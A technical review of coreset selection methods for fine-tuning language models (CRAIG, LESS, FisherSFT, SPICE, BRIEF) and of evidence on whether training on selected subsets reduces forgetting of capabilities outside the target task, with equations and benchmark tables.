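# Coreset Selection and the Preservation of a Fine-Tuned Language Model's Other Capabilities

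## Fine-tuning, forgetting and what counts as a protected capability

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on examples of one task, such as answering chemistry questions or summarising court rulings. The model usually gets better at that task, but it often gets worse at things nobody meant to change, such as writing code, keeping to a requested format or answering in Thai. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. A coreset is a small subset of the training examples chosen to stand in for the whole set, usually to save computation. Training on a coreset might also limit forgetting, since a model that sees fewer and better-chosen examples could learn the task with less effect on its other abilities. Whether it does depends on what training changes inside the model and which changes count as damage.

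### What a training step changes

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by pretraining on a very large body of text, and most then train the model further to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning takes such a model and a collection of prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, and lowers a loss that measures how improbable the model finds each answer:

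$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. A token that the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few surprising tokens can account for most of an example's loss.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training takes a step the opposite way:

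$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta_i \nabla L_{B_i}(\theta_i)$$

$B_i$ is the batch, the few examples whose average loss the step uses, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned on 2,674 chemistry questions for two epochs, which takes about 334 steps with 16 questions per batch or about 84 with 64. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small, constrained correction to them. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, usually the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities from the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical.

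No weight belongs to one task. The same matrices take part in chemistry, in Thai and in refusing a dangerous request, so a step that changes them for one purpose changes the computation for the others. Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on examples of some older ability. For a small step, ordinary calculus gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{i+1}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_i) \approx -\eta_i \, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla L_{B_i}(\theta_i)$$

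To a first approximation, a training step on new data lowers the loss on an old ability if the gradients of the new and old losses point the same way, raises it if they oppose each other, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a small model about one set of invented people and then another, and found that the gradients opposed each other at the start of training on the second set.

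The choice of examples affects forgetting through the batch gradient. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that, if a network's inputs, weights and activation functions stay within bounds, a single step raises the loss on the old task by at most a constant times $\eta_i\sqrt{L_{B_i}}$, plus a smaller second-order term. Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate and $L_{B_i}$ is the loss on the batch. The bound therefore allows more harm from answers to which the model assigns low probability, but such an example does no harm if its gradient agrees with the old task's.

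Teaching a model where one person was born can disturb what it knows about other people. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simplified model of memory in which each fact links a key (the subject and the kind of question) to an answer. Keys share a common part because questions of the form "the hometown of so-and-so is" look alike regardless of the person named. A gradient step on a new fact moves the internal state of every old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. In a high-dimensional space, the parts specific to each person barely overlap, so nearly all of the movement comes from the common part, and the old facts shift together towards the new answers.

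### Gain and retention

The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, including any instruction training it already had. The target task is the one the developer wants to improve. A non-target capability is something the base model can do that the developer does not mean to change. Forgetting is a fall in such a capability below the base model's level; retention is how much of that level remains. Joshi and colleagues reduce all this to two differences:

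$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{prior}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

In one of their chemistry runs on Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights, target accuracy rose from 33.9% to 68.6%, while the average over nine categories of older abilities fell from 61.9% to 60.5%. Other researchers measure forgetting differently. Prashant and colleagues define it as a rise in loss on old examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, count any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, including changes that may not affect accuracy.

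Retention scores are meaningful only alongside the gain on the target task, since a model trained with a learning rate of zero retains everything. Prashant and colleagues report a similar case. They taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and tested it on held-out questions, where the base model scored 53.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score to 83.5% but lowered the average across four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. A method that skips the most surprising tokens raised the benchmark average by 0.6 points, but scored only 53.8% on the held-out questions. The skipped tokens presumably included the names and facts that the model had to learn.

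Joshi and colleagues combine the differences in two ways. One adds them, and the other sets a limit on forgetting and takes the largest gain within that limit. Adding them gives a one-point gain in chemistry the same weight as a one-point loss on the old-ability average, which a hospital or a law firm might not accept. Both methods need runs with matched training settings, because Joshi and colleagues also found runs with almost the same gain whose retention differed by nine points due to learning rate and batch size alone.

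Comparing selectors also requires repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same test. With that much variation between seeds, a two-point advantage on a single run is not evidence that one selector is better than another.

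### Lost knowledge, lost format, changed habits

A lower score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it when asked in the usual way. Zheng and colleagues saw accuracy on an old question-answering task drop from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on data about new people. They then briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100%, and to 96% when they did the same with the model from the end of the new training. Since the test questions were not in the retraining data, the answers must have survived in the weights.

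Palit and colleagues got a similar result without any old data. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts and then subtracted a single dominant direction from the update to each weight matrix. The model could then recall most of the old facts again, so fine-tuning had hidden that knowledge without erasing it. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

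Some losses come from changes in answer format rather than lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model that, when asked who was president of the United States, may answer and then continue into program code, which makes the answer hard for the grader to find. Joshi and colleagues saw the same tendency. At their highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free writing, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Wrong and unreadable answers are both failures for the user, but the distinction matters for the remedy because a few old examples may restore a lost format but cannot restore a lost fact.

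*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to sort these effects. It divides a model's abilities into three groups. CAN covers what the model can do when well prompted: knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, and robustness to rephrasing or to another language. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how readily it refuses and how much it writes. HOW covers execution, from obeying format rules to calling tools and citing sources. The suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks. For instance, it tests how a model handles an incomplete request by cutting off the last 100 tokens of long prompts, which contained the question.

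They fine-tuned seven instruction-trained models, from 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. Each model saw 60,000 examples once, half of them from the target domain and half general. The results are percentages of the base model's score, not points. For legal training, averaged within each model family:

| Ability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (HOW) | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
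| Coverage of the needed information (WILL) | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers (WILL) | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and the like (WILL) | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

General knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma and held steady in Qwen. Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%, with the largest drop in Llama. Model size was a poor predictor of these losses, but the type of training mattered a good deal. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced performance by 12.7% on average, compared with 2.7% for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer and compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. Data size, domain mix, learning rate and batch size were matched in this comparison, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

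In one of their cases, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test after legal training, but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. Testing only the first two would have missed the loss. Retention figures also don't show whether the training improved the model's legal skills. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, every legally trained version of the model scored within 1% of the original, though the training may have improved skills that LegalBench doesn't test.

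Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring losses as relative percentages makes stronger models look more stable than they are, because an eight-point loss is 10% for a model that started at 80 and 20% for one that started at 40. They also don't call every change a harm. A law firm may want shorter answers, and a model that refuses more incomplete requests could be less useful or more careful. Someone has to decide which abilities to protect, and how far each may fall, before a change can be called forgetting.

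### What an average conceals

That decision goes wrong easily if the only number is a mean. In this invented example the average barely moves:

| Benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Commonsense | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| Code | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Instruction following | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Average | 64.0 | 63.8 | −0.2 |

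Averages also hide changes in real runs. The 1.4-point average fall in the chemistry run above included a 9-point fall in instruction following and a 6-point rise in code. The same problem occurs within a single benchmark. If 100 questions go from right to wrong and 100 others from wrong to right, the score does not change, so Harmon and colleagues count the two kinds of flip separately. They also subtract the flips that guessing would produce, because two models guessing at random on two-option questions would appear to "forget" a quarter of them.

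The evidence is mixed on how many abilities one must test. Joshi and colleagues found that scores in most of their nine categories rose and fell together across runs, and that three categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) were enough to pick the same training settings as all nine. Thede and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between abilities, with a median of 0.21. The most likely reason for the difference is that Joshi and colleagues mainly varied how hard they trained one model on one task, which affects all abilities at once, whereas Thede and colleagues varied the model, the domain and the method, and also measured habits such as verbosity. Changing which examples a model sees may be closer to the second situation. If so, that would be a reason to use a wide range of tests when evaluating a selector, the rule that picks the examples.

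### The question, and three things one can select

The problem starts with a base model, a target pool (all the examples available for the target task), a budget (how many of them training may use) and a fixed training procedure. Can a selector find a subset within the budget that produces as much target gain as the full pool, while keeping every protected capability within a stated distance of the base model's? And does that subset beat a random one of the same size, trained for the same number of updates? A more probing question is how much forgetting would remain even with an oracle, a selector that knows in advance the effect of training on every possible subset.

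"Selection" covers three different operations, and results for one do not carry over to another. Coreset selection proper means keeping or dropping whole target examples, though some methods give high-loss examples less weight instead. A developer can also select within an example, by leaving certain tokens out of the loss or by choosing among several correct responses to the same prompt. This can remove a harmful part of an otherwise useful example, but it can also remove what the example was meant to teach, as seems to have happened with the invented authors.

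The remaining option is to choose extra data from outside the target pool because it exercises old abilities. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ penalises poor or altered predictions on old or self-generated text and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Retention becomes something the training optimises directly. A selector confined to the target pool may consult tests of old abilities while it picks, but the loss that training then minimises contains the target task and nothing else.

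## What a coreset is chosen to preserve

Nobody can train on every possible subset of a pool to see which works best, so a selector relies on an objective, a formula that takes little compute and that its designers expect to track the result of training. These objectives preserve very different things. Researchers now use the word "coreset" for the output of nearly all of them, though it used to have a narrower meaning.

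### Two meanings of the word

Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan coined the term in 2005 for small sets of points that stand in for large ones in geometric covering problems, as Feldman recounts in *Introduction to Core-sets* (2020). In machine-learning terms, let $D$ be the pool and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss of model $\theta$ on example $i$. A subset $S$ with weights $\gamma_j$ is a coreset if, for every model under consideration,

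$$\Big|\sum_{i \in D} \ell_i(\theta) - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\, \ell_j(\theta)\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_{i \in D} \ell_i(\theta)$$

The weight $\gamma_j$ is roughly the number of pool examples that example $j$ represents. Feldman calls a coreset strong if its weighted loss approximates the pool's loss for every model, and weak if this holds only for some models. He warns that definitions vary between papers and that some problems have no small coreset. Even a strong coreset's guarantee applies only to the dataset it was chosen from. A coreset of chemistry questions gives a good estimate of any model's loss on the chemistry pool, but no estimate of its loss on Thai text.

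Work on deep learning has loosened the requirement. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, define the goal as

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subset D,\ |S| \le K} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x, y; \theta^S)\big]$$

where $K$ is the budget, $\theta^S$ is the model after training on $S$, and the average runs over new examples of the same kind as the pool. The subset needs no weights and does not have to approximate anything, as long as the trained model does well at the target. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STAFF*, use the word this way for a subset that a small model scores and the large model then checks. With a fifth of the data removed, their fine-tuned models sometimes did better than with all of it. A subset that beats its pool is evidently not a close approximation of it, so results for one meaning of "coreset" say little about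 the other.

### Matching the pool's gradient

Gradient matching stays closest to the original idea. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, look for the smallest weighted subset that satisfies

$$\max_{\theta} \Big\| \sum_{i \in D} \nabla \ell_i(\theta) - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta) \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

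Checking every $\theta$ is impossible, so the CRAIG algorithm minimises an upper bound on the error. It measures how far apart the gradients of each pair of examples can get, and adds up the distance from every pool example to its nearest representative in $S$. It builds $S$ greedily, each time adding the example that reduces this sum the most. Each example in $S$ is weighted by the number of pool examples it represents. If six examples in a pool of ten share one gradient and the other four share another, one example from each group, with weights 6 and 4, reproduces the pool's gradient exactly.

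Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that when the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, training on the subset ends within about $2\varepsilon/\mu$ of the full-pool solution, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape. Selectors for language models compute gradients at one or a few checkpoints, and the match between the subset's gradients and the full pool's may not last as training continues.

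The weights on the coreset's examples add up to the number of examples in the pool, so one pass over the coreset moves the model about as far as one pass over the whole pool. The coreset saves computation but does not keep the model closer to where it started.

### Scoring examples against a target

A developer may not want to represent the pool at all. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start with a large mixed collection and a handful of examples of the skill they want, and look for the training data that would help most with that skill. They use the same first-order approximation that predicts damage to old abilities, but apply it to the target. The handful of examples serves as a validation set, and the best training examples $z$ are those whose gradients have the largest dot product with the validation gradients. The algorithm has four steps:

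1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the collection for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint $\theta_i$, compute the update $\Gamma(z; \theta_i)$ that each example would cause. This is not quite the gradient, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's step according to its recent history. Multiply the result by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving angles.
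3. Compute and compress the gradients of the validation examples in the same way, and average them within each subtask $j$.
4. Score every example by its similarity to each subtask, take its highest score across subtasks, and keep the top 5%:

$$\text{Inf}(z, j) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \, \cos\!\big(\bar\nabla \ell_j(\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. The cosine replaces the dot product because gradients averaged over a long answer tend to have smaller norms, so the dot product favoured short answers. The warm-up accounted for most of the gain over random data. Training on data selected with gradients from the untouched Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2 on three target benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for data selected after the warm-up.

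The scores LESS assigns to training examples reflect more than shared vocabulary. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS chose an English example of the same task. On the multilingual benchmark containing that question, a model trained on the 5% of about 270,000 examples that LESS selected scored 56.2, compared with 54.0 with the full collection and 52.7 with a random 5%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the model scored 50.2 with the selected data and 51.6 with the full collection.

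LESS scores examples only by their similarity to the validation set, so two equally similar examples get the same score even if one would damage the model's coding ability and the other would not. A developer could add code problems to the validation set, but LESS takes each example's highest score across subtasks, so an example that helped the target task and hurt coding would still rank high. Xia and colleagues also point out that LESS scores each example on its own, so two copies of a good example both score highly, although the second adds little.

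### Information and conflict

Selectors based on information deal with duplicates directly. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, treat the last layer of a language model as a statistical model whose parameters the training data must pin down. Let $x_{i,j}$ be the vector that the model computes just before it assigns probabilities to the $j$-th token of sentence $i$. The objective is

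$$\max_{|S| \le K} \ \log\det\Big(I + \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j x_{i,j}\, x_{i,j}^\top\Big)$$

The determinant grows with the volume of an ellipsoid that stretches in every direction the chosen tokens cover. If the first choice is a one-token sentence with vector $(1,0)$, the determinant is 2. Adding a second sentence with the same vector raises it to 3, but adding one with $(0,1)$ raises it to 4. FisherSFT repeatedly adds the sentence that gives the largest increase. The objective is submodular, which means that an example's contribution never increases as the subset grows. For such objectives, this greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

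The formula simplifies the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The full Fisher matrix has a row for every combination of vector component and vocabulary word, easily a hundred million rows. Deb and colleagues replace it with a lower bound that drops the predicted probabilities, so the score does not depend on how probable the model rates the answer. In their idealised last-layer model, prediction error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of chosen sentences.

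On artificial data with a vocabulary of 20 tokens, 1,000 sentences chosen by FisherSFT matched the lowest worst-case error that any rival method reached with 2,000. In another test, GPT-4o compared continuations from copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on subsets of Shakespeare chosen either by FisherSFT or at random. It rated the FisherSFT continuation as more fluent Shakespeare in 56% to 80% of comparisons. FisherSFT is intended to determine the target model's parameters efficiently, and neither its objective nor these tests address what GPT-2 could do before fine-tuning.

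Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, use a similar measure but compute it from each example's full gradient $g_i$, and subtract a penalty for conflict:

$$F(S) = \log\det\Big(I + \beta \sum_{i \in S} g_i g_i^\top\Big)$$

$$\text{score}(x \mid S) = F(S \cup \{x\}) - F(S) - \lambda \max\{0,\, -\cos(g_x, \bar g_S)\}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 by default), and $\bar g_S$ is the average gradient of the examples already selected. The penalty therefore applies to a candidate that would undo what those examples teach, whether or not it would harm the model's other abilities. If the selected examples happen to be damaging the model's Thai, a candidate that pushed the weights back would be penalized too.

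In practice, a smaller model with about half a billion weights computes the gradients used to pick 12 examples from every 120. The subset is reset after each training step, so $\bar g_S$ covers only a few recent choices. The theory also supports the penalty only loosely. Chang and colleagues prove that an example loses information value according to the squared dot products between its gradient and those of the chosen examples. Squaring removes the sign, so their bound treats agreement and opposition alike, whereas the penalty counts only opposition. Their evidence for the one-sided penalty is that average scores dropped in experiments when they set $\lambda$ to zero.

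### Difficulty and diversity

Cheaper selectors need no gradients. *Instruction-Following Difficulty*, or IFD, comes from *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) and is still in use. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) writes it as a ratio of perplexities:

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Perplexity (PPL) is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The numerator is the perplexity of the answer given the instruction, and the denominator is the perplexity of the answer alone. If including the instruction lowers the average loss from 2.0 to 1.5, IFD is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. A ratio close to 1 means that the instruction barely helped the model predict the answer, and selection by IFD treats this as a sign that the model has something to learn. A ratio above 1 means that the instruction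 made the answer less likely, so the two may not belong together.

Preferring difficult examples could increase forgetting, because the bound that Prashant and colleagues proved allows more damage from answers with a high loss. A selector that favoured high loss would choose more of these answers. IFD favours them only indirectly, since a ratio near 1 can come from two low perplexities as well as two high ones.

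Diversity selectors aim to cover the pool. The k-center method chooses $S$ so that the pool example farthest from its nearest representative is as close as possible:

$$\min_{S} \ \max_{i \in D \setminus S} \ \min_{j \in S} \ d(i, j)$$

*Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) combines diversity with a quality rating $q_i$ for each example:

$$\max_{|S| \le K} \ \sum_{i \in S} \log q_i^2 + \log\det(K_S)$$

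$K_S$ is a table of similarities between the chosen examples, and its determinant drops towards zero when two of them are nearly alike. A rule that favours a large determinant therefore favours diverse examples, which might protect an old ability by accident. If a chemistry pool contains a few questions in Thai, a diverse subset will probably keep one or two of them, whereas a random tenth of the pool might keep none. A diversity rule can only select from the pool, however, so it can't add Thai questions if there are none.

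### A faithful subset forgets as much as its pool

A coreset in the original sense sounds like a safe choice, because it preserves what the full data would have taught. It preserves the damage as well. Write $e$ for the pool's gradient minus the coreset's weighted gradient. After one step of size $\eta$ from the same starting point, the loss on an old ability differs between the two runs by approximately

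$$\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot e \ \le\ \eta\, \|\nabla L_{\text{old}}\| \, \|e\|$$

Any difference in forgetting between training on the coreset and training on the pool shrinks as the error shrinks. In the bowl-shaped case, this also holds at the end of training. If $L_{\text{old}}$ changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance in the weights, the old loss after training on the coreset is within $2G\varepsilon/\mu$ of the old loss after training on the pool. With the same settings, a perfect coreset of the legal data that Thede and colleagues used to train Llama would therefore have reproduced the 13.5% fall in instruction following.

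At equal step sizes and numbers of steps, training on a subset can cause less forgetting than training on the full pool only if the subset's gradient differs from the pool's. A selector that minimises this difference, $\|e\|$, limits any reduction in forgetting as well as any increase. LESS, FisherSFT and SPICE do not aim to match the pool, so their subsets can cause either less forgetting or more, but their objectives do not favour either outcome.

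### The same total from different parts

Faithfulness is also hard to achieve for more than one capability at a time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIEF*, argue that gradient matching can get the sum right and its parts wrong. They split the fine-tuning loss, averaged over the tokens of the answer, into two terms:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}_{L_{\text{KN}}} \ \underbrace{-\ \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}}_{L_{\text{IF}}}$$

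The knowledge term $L_{\text{KN}}$ measures how unlikely the answer is without the instruction. The instruction-following term $L_{\text{IF}}$ measures how much the instruction changes that, and it equals the logarithm of IFD. If adding the instruction lowers an answer's loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the knowledge term is 2.0 and the instruction-following term is −0.5. The two terms add up exactly to the loss with the instruction, but their names overstate what they measure. A fluent but false answer can have a low $L_{\text{KN}}$, which also reflects style and format.

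A hypothetical pool contains two examples, with gradients from a model that has only two parameters. The selector is allowed to keep one example and gives it a weight of 2.

| | Knowledge part | Instruction part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Example B | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Pool: A + B | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Coreset: 2 × A | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
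| Pool minus coreset | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The total has no error, but the error in each part has the same length as the part itself. A selector that compares only totals treats A and B as duplicates.

This mismatch between the parts does no harm by itself. The training step uses only the total, so the coreset changes the weights exactly as the pool would, with the same effect on every ability. The mismatch matters when the parts change at different rates. Suppose the model learns the style of the answers and the knowledge parts shrink by half. The pool's gradient is now (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3), while the coreset's is (2, 0) + (0, 4) = (2, 4). The error is a third as long as the pool's gradient, and training on the coreset no longer follows training on the pool. Training on a subset that matched both parts would still follow it.

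BRIEF therefore minimises the sum of the two errors, $\|e_{\text{KN}}\| + \|e_{\text{IF}}\|$, which can never be smaller than the error of the total. After a warm-up on a random 5% of the pool, it computes both gradients for every example and combines the distances between examples:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, d^{\text{KN}}_{ij} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, d^{\text{IF}}_{ij}$$

For a given $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the method selects examples greedily and assigns weights as CRAIG does. An outer search chooses $\alpha$ to balance the two errors. At each step, it tries two values and discards the third of the range next to the worse one.

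Shen and colleagues tested the method with four pools, three models and nine benchmarks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a general pool of about 900,000 examples, with these average scores:

| What the selector matches | Six "knowledge" tests | Three "instruction" tests | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random subset) | 38.7 | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Total gradient (CRAIG) | 38.9 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
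| Knowledge gradient only | 42.5 | 35.2 | 40.1 |
| Instruction gradient only | 40.1 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| Both gradients (BRIEF) | 42.4 | 41.4 | 42.1 |

BRIEF scored within a point of the full pool's 42.9 and beat every other selector by about three points. It also led by about two points on Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The results in the table fit the argument that each part needs its own constraint, but matching the instruction gradient alone beat CRAIG even on the knowledge tests, and CRAIG was barely better than random selection. CRAIG may have approximated the total gradient poorly, in which case the experiment does not isolate the effect of mismatched parts. The grouping of the tests is also debatable. The "instruction" group consists of reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and logic puzzles, while the "knowledge" group includes mathematics and programming. None of the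 nine tests checks whether a model follows a requested format.

Four epochs with BRIEF took about a quarter of the computation of four epochs on the full pool, and selecting the coreset accounted for about four-fifths of BRIEF's computation. But a single epoch on the full pool took slightly less computation than BRIEF and scored 40.9, which was 1.2 points lower.

Two other selectors in the same comparison had similar averages but very different scores on individual tests. DSIR, which matches short word sequences to a reference set (here drawn from MMLU), averaged 37.0, and TAGCOS, which clusters gradients, averaged 37.3. DSIR scored 61.7 on MMLU and 35.4 on a programming test, while TAGCOS scored 42.1 and 50.0. *In2Core* (2024) also reports similar averages with larger differences within them. A small Gemma model trained on half of a chat dataset, chosen by estimated influence on held-out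 conversations, averaged 30% on MMLU, against 32% with all the data, but the gaps in some subjects were around 10 to 25%. Both averages are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some of those gaps may be noise. The 20-point MMLU difference between DSIR and TAGCOS is much harder to attribute to chance, because those scores are averages of three runs.

Shen and colleagues' coreset retains the effect of training on the full pool, although they describe it as retaining both capabilities. They compare fine-tuned models with each other, not with the original models, so their scores do not measure forgetting. Splitting the loss into more terms would not account for abilities that the pool never exercises, because the terms must still add up to the loss on the pool's own answers.

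## Training on a selected tenth of the target data

*NADS* (Zhang, Wu and Du, 2026) measured whether training on subsets chosen by LESS, FisherSFT and SPICE causes more or less forgetting than training on the full pool. NADS is a method that adds data to preserve a model's old predictions, and the three selectors served as a comparison. That comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether a coreset protects abilities outside the target task.

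### Code training

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Meta's LLaMA3.2-3B, Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 3, 4 and 9 billion weights. They trained each one on Magicoder, a set of about 111,000 programming examples, using either all of it or the 10% that a selector picked. They measured target performance on HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems and counts a program as correct if it passes every unit test. They measured general ability on four other benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), OpenBookQA (elementary science), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems).

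Training on all the data lowered the general average of LLaMA3.2-3B from 42.96 to 37.47, a loss of 5.49 points. With the LESS subset the average was 40.73, so 3.26 of those points, or 59%, were not lost. The same calculation works for any run:

$$\text{share of loss avoided} = \frac{A_{\text{subset}} - A_{\text{full}}}{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{full}}}$$

where $A$ is the general average.

| Model | Training data | General average | Loss avoided | HumanEval |
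|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | None (base model) | 42.96 | | 28.16 |
| | All | 37.47 | 0% | 45.13 |
| | 10%, LESS | 40.73 | 59% | 43.01 |
| | 10%, FisherSFT | 39.97 | 46% | 41.85 |
| | 10%, SPICE | 40.37 | 53% | 42.61 |
| Gemma3-4B | None (base model) | 47.24 | | 35.77 |
| | All | 40.33 | 0% | 58.17 |
| | 10%, LESS | 44.93 | 67% | 57.07 |
| | 10%, FisherSFT | 45.12 | 69% | 53.62 |
| | 10%, SPICE | 45.15 | 70% | 56.46 |
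| Qwen3.5-9B | None (base model) | 63.12 | | 61.05 |
| | All | 57.52 | 0% | 75.82 |
| | 10%, LESS | 60.20 | 48% | 72.81 |
| | 10%, FisherSFT | 59.90 | 43% | 71.80 |
| | 10%, SPICE | 60.45 | 52% | 72.35 |

All nine models trained on subsets forgot less than the models trained on the full data, but they still ended 2.1 to 3.2 points below their base models. They also learned somewhat less, scoring 1.1 to 4.6 points lower on HumanEval than the models trained on the full data and keeping 73% to 95% of the gain from full training. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smallest deficit is fewer than two problems, but all nine models scored lower. Chang and colleagues had reported that SPICE, with 10% of an instruction-tuning pool, matched or beat training on the full pool across eight benchmarks. On Magicoder, it fell 1.7 to 3.5 points short of full training.

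The choice of selector mattered much less than using only a tenth of the data. For each model, the best and worst selectors differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points in general average, while the subsets beat the full pool by 2.4 to 4.8 points. LESS and FisherSFT had similar effects on old abilities despite their very different objectives. Even with its conflict penalty, SPICE's general average was only 0.03 to 0.55 points above FisherSFT's.

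Small differences like these may be noise. Zhang and colleagues describe the error attached to each score as a standard deviation over three seeds, but the numbers look more like the benchmarks' sampling error. On HellaSwag, the reported error is between 0.49 and 0.55 percentage points for every fine-tuned model in the code comparison, and a score of 55% on that test's 10,042 questions has a sampling error of 0.50 points. Variation across three training runs is unlikely to be so similar for every model. The subsets' advantage over the full pool is probably still real, because it recurs in all three models, but the ranking of the selectors is much less certain.

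### Inside the general average

Gemma's apparent larger benefit from selection comes from one benchmark, GSM8K. Full training lowered its score there from 36.69 to 23.78, while SPICE kept it at 35.61, avoiding 92% of the drop. In the same run, SPICE avoided only 10% of the drop on OpenBookQA, where the base model scored 34.60, the fully trained model 31.27 and the SPICE model 31.60. Excluding GSM8K, the three selectors avoided between 48% and 51% of Gemma's loss, similar to the results for the other two models.

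On LLaMA3.2-3B, selection was weakest at preserving mathematics. The GSM8K score fell from 27.90 to 20.75 with full training and to 23.73 with the LESS subset, so selection avoided 42% of the loss, compared with 81% on OpenBookQA. A developer who needed the model's arithmetic would still have lost over four points on GSM8K, although the general average fell by only 2.2.

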